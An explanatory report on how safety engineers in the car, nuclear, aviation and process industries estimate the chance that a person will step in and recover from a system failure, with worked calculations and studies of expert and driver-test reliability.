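# Expert judgments that a human will step in successfully: how they are made and how often they are wrong

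## What is being estimated when someone says a human will step in?

Cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and, more recently, software agents built on AI models sometimes fail, and the people who vouch for their safety often argue that someone will correct the failure. For example, they may argue that a driver will take the wheel, or that a reviewer will stop a bad command before it runs. This is usually called recovery, which means that a person notices a failure, works out what to do and does it before harm occurs. Experts mostly have to judge whether recovery will happen, because few people have been observed facing the exact failure. A design that no regulator would accept by itself may pass once an analyst assumes that a competent person will step in when it fails.

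Some cars can steer themselves down the middle of a lane while the driver supervises. If the system stays on but steers too weakly on a fast divided highway, the car may drift towards a rigid object beside the road. The safety argument then depends on the claim that the driver will steer back. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), prepared for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, rates this situation "simply controllable" for an engaged driver. It grades the fault B, on a scale running up to D that sets how strictly a manufacturer must guard against it. For a driver whose attention is elsewhere, it grades the same fault D. The electronics, the kind of road and the resulting crash are the same in both cases, and only the prediction about the driver differs.

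Car engineers estimate controllability, which ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic faults in cars, defines as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". NHTSA's analysts had reason to doubt that these reactions would be timely. One study they consulted found that a disengaged driver began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration, but others suggested that about ten seconds might pass before the driver's attention returned to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 306 metres in ten. The 0.7-second figure also assumes that the driver gets a warning, which does not happen when a system fails silently.

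Safety analysts use the term "credit for human action" for the reduction in estimated risk that an analysis allows because the analyst expects a person to recover the situation. In the car example, it is the drop from D to B. The term is common in the nuclear industry, where the US regulator, the NRC, warned plant owners in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) against crediting operators too freely in place of automatic equipment. At the Prairie Island plant in 1995, a test showed that the emergency water intake built to survive an earthquake could not deliver its design flow. The owner responded that operators would shut off nonessential cooling loads. To give them time, the owner assumed that a canal not built to survive an earthquake would still supply water for at least an hour after one. The claim about the operators therefore depended on the canal, which the plant's safety analysis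 had never evaluated for that purpose. The NRC took enforcement action.

### The steps of recovery

For a human to step in successfully, the failure must first be perceptible, through an alarm or at least some change in what the machine is doing. The person must then notice it, diagnose it, choose the right action and complete that action in time.

NRC's current method for estimating human error in nuclear plants follows much the same sequence, with detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action, plus coordination where several teams are involved. Analysts estimate the chance of failure at each stage on the assumption that the earlier stages went well. They treat time separately. If *P*c is the chance that people make a mistake although they have enough time, and *P*t is the chance that the job takes longer than the plant allows even at a normal pace and without complications, then the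 chance that the whole action fails is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t).

With both at 10%, the action fails 19% of the time.

Aviation research shows why the steps of an intervention should be considered separately, since most of the delay can come after a person first reacts. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, review a simulator trial by Beringer and Harris in which private pilots met autopilot faults. When the fault drove the aircraft's pitch trim, 25 pilots took 10.46 seconds on average to respond. They then took another 35.4 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker that fixed the problem, and one pilot took nearly 110.

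Pilots can fail to diagnose a problem even when someone tells them the symptoms. Chandra and colleagues describe a study by Au in which the experimenter read out the cues of a failure to airline pilots seated in front of a poster of their own flight deck. The pilots had trouble identifying the cause and choosing the right procedure, though they were not under stress or flying a plane. Pilots who promptly choose the right response may still carry it out badly. In a 1986 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots responded to warnings that they were approaching the ground within about five seconds, but in many encounters they pulled up too gently and too slowly to survive.

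Now put numbers on the steps. Suppose the failure is perceptible, and each of the four remaining steps succeeds 95% of the time given that the steps before it succeeded. The chance of recovery is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If a recovery takes four independent steps and an expert thinks each is 95% likely to succeed, the whole recovery succeeds only about 81% of the time. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time. If a fifth of the failures that the person is supposed to correct give no perceptible sign, the 81% falls to 65%, because even a skilled person can't respond to those failures.

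Automation itself weakens some of these steps. Automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has usually worked and so miss its failures, mainly impairs noticing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends instead of seeking or weighing other evidence, and it mainly impairs diagnosis and choice. Both make the chance of recovery depend partly on how well the machine normally performs, so an estimate made for an unreliable prototype may not apply to the more reliable finished product.

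The multiplication above works because each 95% already takes the earlier steps into account. Analysts go wrong when they take a general success rate for each step and multiply those rates as if the steps were unrelated. Distraction shows the trouble. Imagine a driver who is inattentive 10% of the time, who succeeds at each step 99% of the time when attentive and 59% of the time when not. Averaged over all driving, each step still succeeds 95% of the time. But the chance of getting through all four is

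0.9 × 0.99⁴ + 0.1 × 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88.

So multiplying the averages here would have underestimated the chance of recovery, because a driver who has noticed the fault is probably attentive, and an attentive driver will probably manage the rest. The 88% is still not reassuring, because it describes neither kind of driver. An attentive driver recovers 96% of the time and a distracted one 12%. A test on attentive volunteers would produce the 96% figure, but a real fault might happen to a distracted driver.

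The same mistake becomes dangerous when the analyst counts on a backup. Suppose two people watch for the fault, each misses it 5% of the time, and the same distraction affects both. If their lapses were unrelated, both would miss it 0.25% of the time. With the earlier figures, both miss it about 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times as often.

Nuclear analysts meet this problem between separate actions as well as within one. NRC (2025) uses the word dependency for the effect that failure in one human action has on the actions that follow. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, distinguish two causes. Two actions may rely on the same procedure, cue or training, so that failure in one is evidence that the other may fail too. The earlier failure may also make the next action harder by adding stress and using up time. In their case study, operators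 must open a relief valve by hand after a plant has lost all its AC power. Allowing for dependency lowered the estimated chance of error in the second task when the first had gone well, the same direction as in the driver's arithmetic.

### Four ways to be wrong

The simplest error is to get the success rate wrong, as when an expert expects 95 drivers in 100 to steer back and only 80 do. An estimate that is too high makes the design look safer than it is, and one that is too low may lead a designer to spend money on a fault that people handle well.

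An expert may also state too little uncertainty. Experts often give a range with an estimate, and the true value should fall inside about nine in ten of their 90% ranges. For driver response times, an analyst who had read only the study of warnings might have given a range of half a second to one second. That range would be fair for a driver who hears the alarm, but it would miss by a factor of ten for a driver whose attention takes ten seconds to return.

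Experts also judge which cases are harder than others, and engineers decide where to add alarms or automatic protection largely by that ranking. An expert whose estimates are right on average may still rank the cases wrongly. Beringer and Harris tested four autopilot faults. A slow change of pitch, at 0.2 degrees per second, was the hardest to diagnose but not the hardest to correct, and a slow roll was the easiest to correct but not the easiest to diagnose, so an expert who considers only one of these steps will put the four faults in the wrong order.

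Finally, the expert may judge a scenario other than the one that occurs. In 1996 the owner of the Salem Unit 2 reactor changed the procedure by which operators switch emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. The new design assumed that they would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found that the owner had too little evidence for the tightest case, in which a particular valve failed to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the owner had timed crews on an easier accident, without the extra steps the failure would require.

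Such mismatches often begin with the question. In *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992) observe that experts and analysts often make assumptions that the other did not intend. They recommend checking whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking for more information, a test that Spetzler and Staël von Holstein proposed in 1975. "Will the driver steer back if lane centering fails?" does not pass this test. The clairvoyant would need to know the speed, the curve of the road, whether an alarm sounds, what the driver is doing, and how far the car may stray before the answer becomes no.

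### Calibration

Winkler and colleagues argue that an event such as an accident at a given plant next year has no "true" probability for an expert to discover. The expert's number expresses a degree of belief, and another expert with other information may reasonably hold a different one. If an expert gives a driver a 95% chance of recovering and the driver fails, that failure alone does not show that the estimate was wrong.

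A long series of judgments can be checked for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Things a well-calibrated expert calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The table gives invented results for an expert who judged 300 recovery scenarios that testers then ran.

| Stated chance of recovery | Scenarios | Recoveries | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
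| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 80% | 50 | 37 | 74% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 99% | 100 | 86 | 86% |

This expert is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident at every higher level. In the bottom row, the expert expected one failure and there were fourteen. Safety arguments rely most on that row, because analysts rarely ask to count human intervention as a safeguard when its chance of success is only 60%.

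People recovered in 234 of the 300 scenarios, or 78%. An expert who had answered "78%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped find the dangerous cases. Some scoring formulas therefore reward experts for distinguishing likely recoveries from unlikely ones, as well as for calibration.

### Why few of these claims meet a test

Filling in such a table for real failures is difficult, especially in the bottom row. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers recover from a fault, a tester would need 299 recoveries in a row, each by a different driver, because a driver can be taken by surprise only once. Serious faults on the road are too rare and too varied to provide such a series on their own.

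When faults do occur, the records may not show them. NHTSA's analysts searched two national crash databases and found no code that would identify a crash caused by a lane-keeping failure. A keyword search of vehicle owners' complaints returned twelve complaints, from people who may not have known how the system worked. If a driver feels the car drift and steers back, there is no crash to record, and the driver may not bother to complain. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often drivers step in successfully.

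Aviation has better records, but how often crews appear to cope depends heavily on which records are used. Chandra and colleagues report that a working group, using audits of normal flights, identified malfunctions as a threat to managing the flight path on 20% of flights. Accident files miss most of the crews who coped, since a malfunction handled well seldom ends in an accident. Reports that crews file themselves probably miss many of them too, because crews have the least reason to write up an uneventful recovery. Burian and Barshi reviewed 107 such reports of emergencies and abnormal events and found that 25 described a situation handled well, so treating the reports as a fair sample would probably understate how often crews cope.

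Even when the record is complete, someone has to decide what counted as success. Roelen and Wever compared pilots' actions with the aircraft manufacturer's manual in a study of 476 accidents, which Chandra and colleagues also review. They marked a response as incorrect if the pilots had followed their airline's manual where it differed from the manufacturer's.

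## How do safety engineers turn a judgment about people into a number?

Safety engineers seldom have counts of successful recoveries, but they still have to include a value in their calculations for how likely a person is to step in successfully. Each industry has its own procedure for setting that value, and each relies on judgment about people at a different step.

### Cars

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each dangerous malfunction, in each driving situation where it could occur, for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how common the driving situation is. E3 covers situations that take up 1% to 10% of driving time, and E4 covers anything more common. Controllability has four classes.

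| Class | Description | Drivers or others involved who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The percentages come from an annex that ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) marks as informative, so they are guidance and not requirements.

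The engineers then look up the three ratings in a table to find the integrity level, the A-to-D grade that the lane-centering fault received. QM ("quality management") means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The table entries for S3 are as follows.

| Controllability | Exposure E4 | Exposure E3 | Exposure E2 | Exposure E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers cope) | D | C | B | A |
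| C2 (at least 90% cope) | C | B | A | QM |
| C1 (at least 99% cope) | B | A | QM | QM |

When a fault can kill (S3) and can occur in everyday driving (E4), engineers must design to level D if they judge that fewer than 90% of drivers would cope. The level falls to C if they judge that 90% would cope, and to B at 99%. Lower levels allow less strict engineering. For example, one hardware target in ISO 26262 limits the share of the failure rate that comes from faults that can cause the hazard on their own. The limit is 1% at level D, 3% at C and 10% at B.

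When all three ratings are above zero, the full table depends only on the sum of their digits. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A step of controllability therefore counts as much as a step of severity. Engineers who move a fault from C3 to C2 lower the total by as much as if they had shown that the victims would probably survive.

Adjacent controllability classes are supposed to differ by a factor of ten, and their upper limits do, since up to 1% of drivers fail to control a C1 fault and up to 10% a C2 fault. Faults in the same class can still differ widely. For example, C2 includes faults that 2% of drivers fail to control and faults that 9% fail to control. The range is wider in C3, which includes both a fault that 89% of drivers can control and one that nobody can.

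The definition of C2 also leaves room for judgment. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that it does not specify which drivers the 90% refers to or how often "usually" means. If "usually" means just over half the time, and the other 10% of drivers never avoid harm, a fault could qualify as C2 even though drivers avoid harm only about 45% of the time.

Controllability attracts attention partly because engineers have little discretion over the other two ratings. In *Agonising over ASILs*, Ellims and Monkhouse describe rating the faults of an electric motor inside a car's wheel. In their view, the physics of the crash determines severity and exposure is mostly a matter of counting, so controllability is the main way to influence the assessed risk. They found that the annex matched example situations with things a driver might do, mostly holding course or braking, but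 gave little help with building the evidence for a rating. A failing wheel motor pulls the car to one side much as a gust of wind does, so they instead looked up how drivers respond to gusts and steering faults and used that to predict what drivers of their own test vehicle would do.

*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) notes that engineers set the integrity level early, usually before anyone has designed the warnings and controls that affect how drivers react. It also works through an example in which a car with adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to match traffic ahead, exits the highway on a tight curve. The radar may not work properly on the curve, and the car may hit the vehicle in front. The hazard is rated S3 for severity and E2 for exposure. The annex's examples rate the controllability of "unavailability of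 a driver assisting system" at C0 or C1, which makes the result QM. With a rating of C3, the same hazard would need level B.

Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the low rating. The final level might still be higher, because engineers must base it on the worst driving situation they examine. Where no valid statistics exist, Van Eikema Hommes considers severity alone the most conservative basis for the decision, though some in the industry object to the cost.

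### Nuclear plants

Nuclear analysts estimate a human error probability, which is the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task under stated conditions. The methods for doing this are called human reliability analysis.

One widely used method, SPAR-H, starts from base error rates of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, conditions that raise or lower the chance of error: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier for the error rate. *Expert Judgment in Human Reliability Analysis* (Paltrinieri and Øien, 2014) reproduces the values for diagnosis, in which missing procedures raise the error rate by a factor of 50 and ample time can cut it by a factor of 100.

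Imagine a crew that must work out why cooling flow is dropping and then start a second pump. The analyst rates stress as high (×2), the problem as moderately complex (×2) and the displays as poor (×10), and finds the other conditions normal. Multiplying gives

0.01 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 0.4.

With three or more adverse factors, SPAR-H applies a correction. If *N* is the base rate and *F* the product of the multipliers, the corrected probability is

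*P* = *NF* / (*N*(*F* − 1) + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29.

The formula multiplies the odds of failure by *F*. The simpler calculation multiplies the probability instead, which can give a result above one, the maximum for a probability. If the crew also had barely enough time (×10), simple multiplication would give 4, while the formula gives 0.80.

Starting the pump is easier. Stress is the only adverse factor, so the chance of error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Adding diagnosis and action gives a total of about 0.29. If the analyst had rated the displays adequate, only two adverse factors would have remained, no correction would have applied, and the total would have been 0.042, about one-seventh as high.

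SPAR-H's developers took many of their numbers from an older method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps and looks for the closest match to each in a handbook of tasks. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, give examples from its tables, such as 0.001 for choosing the wrong one of several similar displays and 0.01 for failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. A job with one such diagnosis and three steps at 0.001 would fail with probability

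1 − 0.99 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.013,

before the analyst adjusts for stress and for dependency between steps. With THERP, the analyst's judgment goes mostly into dividing up the job and choosing the matching entries. With SPAR-H, it goes into rating the conditions.

People also had to judge what the multipliers should be. In 1995 SPAR-H's developers gave missing procedures a multiplier of 10, although the THERP entry they cited made performance only twice as bad. The multiplier is now 50. The developers had no THERP figure for poor teamwork within a crew, so they likened it to poor training or missing procedures and chose 10. Boring and Blackman report that the multipliers for favourable conditions, which later versions added, came from expert judgment without a direct link to data. They also warn that the effects of different conditions may not multiply in real control rooms. The NRC's current method,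 IDHEAS-ECA, divides a response into stages and also calculates the error probability from the conditions of the task.

Some methods put the question of probability directly to experts. The NRC developed one of them, ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), and Forester and colleagues explain its procedure in a paper that Jain (2004), in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*, circulated to the NRC's safety advisers. A group of trainers, operations staff and risk analysts looks for circumstances that would make a mistake likely, such as an accident that unfolds differently from the training version. The chance of failure is then

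*P*(failure) = Σ *P*(circumstance) × *P*(failure in that circumstance).

Suppose the readings are clear in 90% of cases and misleading in the other 10%. If 1% of crews fail when the readings are clear and 50% fail when they are misleading, the overall chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. Misleading readings account for 0.05 of that. An analyst who considered only the expected version of the accident, in which the readings are clear, would have estimated the chance at 0.01.

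Each member of the group first works alone, estimating the probability of failure as a distribution with seven points. They begin with the worst case, perhaps the weakest crew on shift in the middle of the night, then estimate the best case, and then the middle. This order is meant to keep them from fixing on a central value and adjusting it too little. A facilitator supplies reference points, from 0.5 for "likely" to fail down to 0.001 for "extremely unlikely". The members then explain their distributions to one another and work towards a single one that all accept.

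Forester and colleagues thought the results from three plants were reasonable because the analysts reached consistent estimates and stood by what those estimates implied. But analysts can agree and still all be wrong about the crews.

In absolute probability judgment, a simpler method, experts who know the task each estimate the chance of failure, and an analyst combines their estimates. The result can depend heavily on how the analyst combines them. If one expert says 0.001 and another says 0.1, the ordinary average is about 0.05, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.01.

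In the NRC's *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline for Risk Assessment of Operating Events*, Boring, Gertman and colleagues (2005) reserve expert elicitation for events that matter to risk and cannot be settled with other information. They recommend two or three experts. For equipment, the experts estimate a failure rate and give their reasons, but for human error they fill in SPAR-H worksheets, which keep the estimate closer to tabulated values.

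### Aircraft

Aircraft designers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system does, ask how each function could fail in each phase of flight, and describe the effects on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. They then assign each failure a severity class, which determines how rare it must be. The limits are about one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, one in ten million for a "hazardous" one and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules but allows others.

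In this scheme, the crew's expected behaviour affects the severity class itself, not a separate controllability rating. For example, designers may class a fault that pushes the nose down as major if they expect pilots to notice it at once and correct it with ordinary effort. If they expect some crews to lose control, the fault is catastrophic, and the system must be ten thousand times more reliable.

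Designers may count on the crew to correct a failure if pilots can recognise it and respond without exceptional skill or strength, and without neglecting other safety tasks. The 1988 edition of the FAA's guidance allowed analysts to set the probability of the corrective action to one if the crew could recognise the failure and the workload was not excessive. It also advised that estimating the probability of crew error was not yet feasible.

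Setting that probability to one is a strong assumption about pilots. If the nose-down fault occurred once in 100,000 flight hours, as its "major" rating permits, and one crew in a hundred failed to correct it, the aircraft would crash from this cause once in ten million hours. That is a hundred times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows. To stay within the limit, crews would have to correct the fault at least 99.99% of the time.

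Van Eikema Hommes notes that the aviation software standard, DO-178C, bases its requirements on severity alone, which avoids having to estimate how often software fails. But if designers have rated a failure "major" because they expect pilots to deal with it, the software requirements depend on that expectation too.

Industry groups began to revisit these assumptions after the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft on which the classification of a flight control function depended partly on how pilots would respond. A review by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) included flightcrew assumptions and pilot response time among its twelve topics. In a method from GAMA (2024), designers describe a possible crew error and determine its severity before they consider what might mitigate it.

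### Process plants

Analysts at refineries and chemical plants often use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. One common safeguard is an operator who responds to an alarm, and analysts usually assign it a failure probability of 0.1.

For instance, a plant might expect to lose cooling once in ten years. With an operator at 0.1 and a relief valve at 0.01, the accident frequency is

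0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates one such accident in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard that fails no more than one time in ten. Without credit for the operator, that safeguard could fail only one time in a hundred.

Teaching slides from Purdue University allow credit for the operator only if an alarm actively alerts them, someone is always on duty where the alarm is received, the plant has training and procedures, and the operator has about 20 minutes to respond. Analysts may count the operator only once. An analyst who decides that a plant meets the conditions then usually enters the standard figure.

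The operator's 0.1 probability of failure is hard to trace to measurements of operators. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instruments in process plants, lists it as a typical value in a guidance annex. The same list puts a trained person's probability of failure between 0.0001 and 0.01 without stress, and between 0.5 and 1 under stress. IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction that a company may claim for its ordinary control system to a factor of ten. Alarms often come from that system, so the operator's 0.1 partly reflects the limit on what the company may claim for its equipment.

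This default roughly matches the THERP table that Boring and Blackman discuss in connection with SPAR-H, which implies a failure probability of about 0.1 for a diagnosis within 20 minutes. But that figure is for nuclear control room crews facing a sudden abnormal event, so it is weak support for a default that covers every kind of chemical plant.

Direct evidence would have to come from the plants. According to *LOPA and Human Factors*, a company should validate the failure probability it claims for any safeguard, but measuring human error at a site is troublesome, which is one reason some companies give operators no credit. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) supplies validation methods that the industry's guideline had largely left out. The full 2012 draft of the guideline contained them in two appendices, but the editors kept only a small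 fraction of one appendix in the published 2015 version.

A failure probability of 0.1 is high enough to test with drills. If operators respond correctly in 29 drills in a row, a plant can be 95% confident that they fail less than 10% of the time under drill conditions. *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) notes that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, so the drills would have to come as a surprise during normal work.

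Some analysts calculate a figure for each alarm instead. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that accounts for the time an operator needs to decide and act, weights the performance shaping factors, and includes the other parts of the alarm system. Failures in those parts can leave much less room for operator error. If the alarm equipment fails 5% of the time, the operator can fail only about 5.3% of the time if the whole safeguard is to have a failure probability of 0.1.

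### Defaults, coarse classes and missing uncertainty

All four practices give analysts a ready-made starting point, such as a base rate, an example in an annex or the assumption that pilots will act correctly. This saves effort and makes analyses easier to compare, but a borrowed number can also influence the next expert's opinion. Paltrinieri and Øien planned to have experts check SPAR-H's base rates for use on offshore oil platforms. In their draft questionnaire, experts see the nuclear value for diagnosis, 0.01, and either circle it or mark another power of ten. An expert who sees 0.01 first may stay close to it, and one who believes the answer is 0.03 cannot record that value.

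The scales are coarse partly because the evidence is thin, and nobody can justify saying 93% of drivers rather than 94%. But the classes have sharp boundaries, so a small change of opinion near a boundary can change the design. An engineer who thinks that somewhere between 80% and 97% of drivers would cope must choose between C2 and C3, which are separated at 90%. Once the engineer writes down C2, a reviewer cannot tell that the estimate extended below 90%.

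ATHEANA is the main exception, because its experts record a whole distribution and explain it. SPAR-H can give a range, but it calculates the range from the result itself, so two analysts who choose the same ratings will report the same range even if one is much less sure than the other. For the offshore study, Paltrinieri and Øien considered asking for a low, middle and high estimate of each base rate. They did not plan to ask for a range for the multipliers, although they expected that no data on them existed.

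## How well do expert reviews and driver tests measure controllability?

Car engineers who need evidence for a controllability class can ask colleagues who have assessed similar faults, or expose ordinary drivers to the fault and count how many avoid harm. RESPONSE 3, a project funded by the European Commission in the 2000s, included both methods in a code of practice for driver assistance systems. Manufacturers follow the code voluntarily, according to TRL, a British transport research organisation that reviewed it for the UK government. The code specifies how many drivers a test needs but sets no comparable requirement for an expert review.

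### Are experts better judges than other drivers?

Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, tested whether people with experience of controllability work are better at judging controllability. They reasoned that each fault has one correct rating, so experts' ratings should vary less than other people's. They also expected experts to rate faults as more critical, because experts know the possible consequences of rating a fault too mildly. Finally, they expected experts to change their ratings less when they encountered the same fault again.

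The experts were 19 BMW employees who had taken part in earlier controllability assessments. The comparison group was 33 people from around BMW's development centre who had little or no experience with driver assistance. Everyone spent 15 minutes getting used to the same simulator, which had the front half of a BMW 5 Series as its cabin and did not move.

The participants then drove a 20-minute loop with four scenarios and, without any announcement, drove it again. In two scenarios, a system that steered the car while the driver kept hold of the wheel began to pull to the right on an empty, straight road. In the other two, the system let drivers look away from the road. They were playing a visual search game on the car's screen for a small prize when an alarm sounded for them to take over. An obstacle lay ahead and oncoming traffic blocked the way around it, so they could only brake. Each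 fault came in a milder and a more severe version. After each scenario, they rated how disturbing it had been.

More experienced raters did not agree noticeably more closely with one another. The spread of the ratings differed significantly between the groups in only one of the eight cases. Even if expertise made no difference, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Galaske and colleagues conclude that a company cannot use fewer raters just because they are experts. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so if the spread is the same, the average rating from five experts is twice as uncertain as the average from 20 ordinary drivers.

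The experts' median rating was more critical in all eight cases, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The gap was mostly modest, between about a quarter and two-thirds of a standard deviation. Because the same 19 people rated every case, a few strict individuals could have produced much of this pattern. Galaske and colleagues suggest that companies might use the experts' strictness to reject bad designs early.

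Nobody measured what share of drivers would have avoided harm in these scenarios, so the study does not show whether the experts were right to be stricter. A rating of disturbance also does not translate directly into a controllability class, because an expert may find a sudden pull on the steering wheel very disturbing and still believe that 99% of drivers would correct it.

On the second loop, the experts' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's. So if an expert rates a dozen faults in one session, the ratings will depend partly on the order of the faults.

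A later simulator study, *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015), compared 15 experts with 49 ordinary drivers in seven scenarios of partly automated driving. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) Participants rated how critical each scenario was and how confident they were in that rating. The study also examined how closely a person's second rating of a scenario matched the first (retest reliability).

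Retest reliability matters because it limits accuracy. In standard measurement theory, a rating's correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. If experts' first and second ratings correlated at 0.64, for example, their ratings could correlate with the real difficulty of the scenarios at 0.8 at most. High reliability would not prove accuracy, since an expert can make the same mistake twice. An expert's confidence is useful to an analyst only if confident ratings are right more often than hesitant ones, and checking that requires knowing how drivers fare.

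### How far do safety experts disagree?

The BMW experts rated faults they had just experienced, but engineers who assign integrity levels often have only a written description and a group discussion to go on. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reports a workshop held to find out how much such groups differ. The 12 participants worked in car safety or development, and eight had taken part in technical committee discussions on ISO 26262.

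The participants assessed a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and an emergency stop button, but no steering wheel or pedals. Working in three groups of four, they rated the same two events in each of four rounds. Some members changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. The groups arrived at these integrity levels:

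| Round | Rules | Pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group thought that ordinary quality procedures were enough to guard against hitting a pedestrian, while the other two asked for level C, three steps higher. Twelve people and two events are too few to estimate how often groups disagree this much. But the participants were experienced practitioners using the standard's own table, and a three-step difference would greatly change how a company builds the vehicle.

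Under the rules, severity depended on the type of obstacle and the speeds involved, and controllability depended on how hard the pod could brake, its speed, the distance to the obstacle and the time left before a collision. All three groups eventually agreed on level A for the unwanted braking when they used the rules, but their controllability ratings for both events differed more than they had without them.

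Even where the groups agreed on level A, they disagreed on the ratings behind it. One group rated the severity of unwanted braking one step higher than the others did. The level depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, so that group must have rated exposure or controllability lower.

Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose the highest class. But for the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, exposure varied more than the other two ratings. People have to agree on what to count before they can rate exposure, which Ellims and Monkhouse had called mostly a matter of counting.

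Much of the disagreement came from gaps in the description of the scenario. Even after they had the rules, the groups made different assumptions about the pod and the event, such as whether the pod would hit something head-on or from the side. More detail about the scenario might have brought their judgments closer together than more rules did.

The rules may also have been wrong. The researchers told participants not to question them and left checking their validity to later work. In one part of the controllability table, a pod moving at less than 11 km/h got a worse rating than one moving at 11 to 16 km/h with the same braking power and the same bands of distance and time. Groups that followed that part of the table would have agreed on a doubtful rating.

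The workshop is weaker evidence about how well experts predict what drivers will do, because the pod had no driver. Nobody could steer it, though a passenger could press the stop button and a pedestrian could step aside.

Expert motorcycle riders agreed more closely. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa, 2015), they rode real motorcycles in tests that reproduced throttle faults. When the motorcycle accelerated unexpectedly, the riders gave similar ratings, which ranged from C0 to C3 depending on how strongly it accelerated. They all rated unexpected slowing in a turn C0. The riders had felt the same fault, so they had to imagine less than Khastgir's groups did, but they still had to guess how a less skilled rider would manage.

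Experts can avoid some guesswork by rating what drivers have already done. Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues developed a standard scheme that trained raters use to score videos of drivers taking back control (*Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*). The experts are then scoring a driver test, so this method still requires recruiting drivers.

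### What 20 passes in a row can prove

The RESPONSE 3 driver test uses at least 20 ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system. The testers decide beforehand what counts as a pass, such as avoiding a collision, and the system passes only if every driver passes.

If a share *p* of all drivers could cope with the fault, and the testers pick *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* pass is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For a system that 85% of drivers can control,

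0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039.

If only 85% of drivers could control a system, all 20 drivers in a test would cope about one time in 26, and a worse system would pass even less often. When all 20 drivers cope, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that more than 85% of all drivers would. The 95% is not the chance that the system is good enough, which also depends on how many bad systems companies submit for testing. If a company tested only bad systems, every system that passed would still be bad.

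To find the number of drivers needed for other levels, set *p*ⁿ at no more than 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*.

In *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces*, Forster, Naujoks and Keinath (2021) calculated that 19 drivers are enough for 85%. They also calculated how many drivers a test needs if some fail. The same binomial calculation gives the following minimum numbers of drivers at 95% confidence.

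| Share of drivers to demonstrate | Drivers needed if none fails | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

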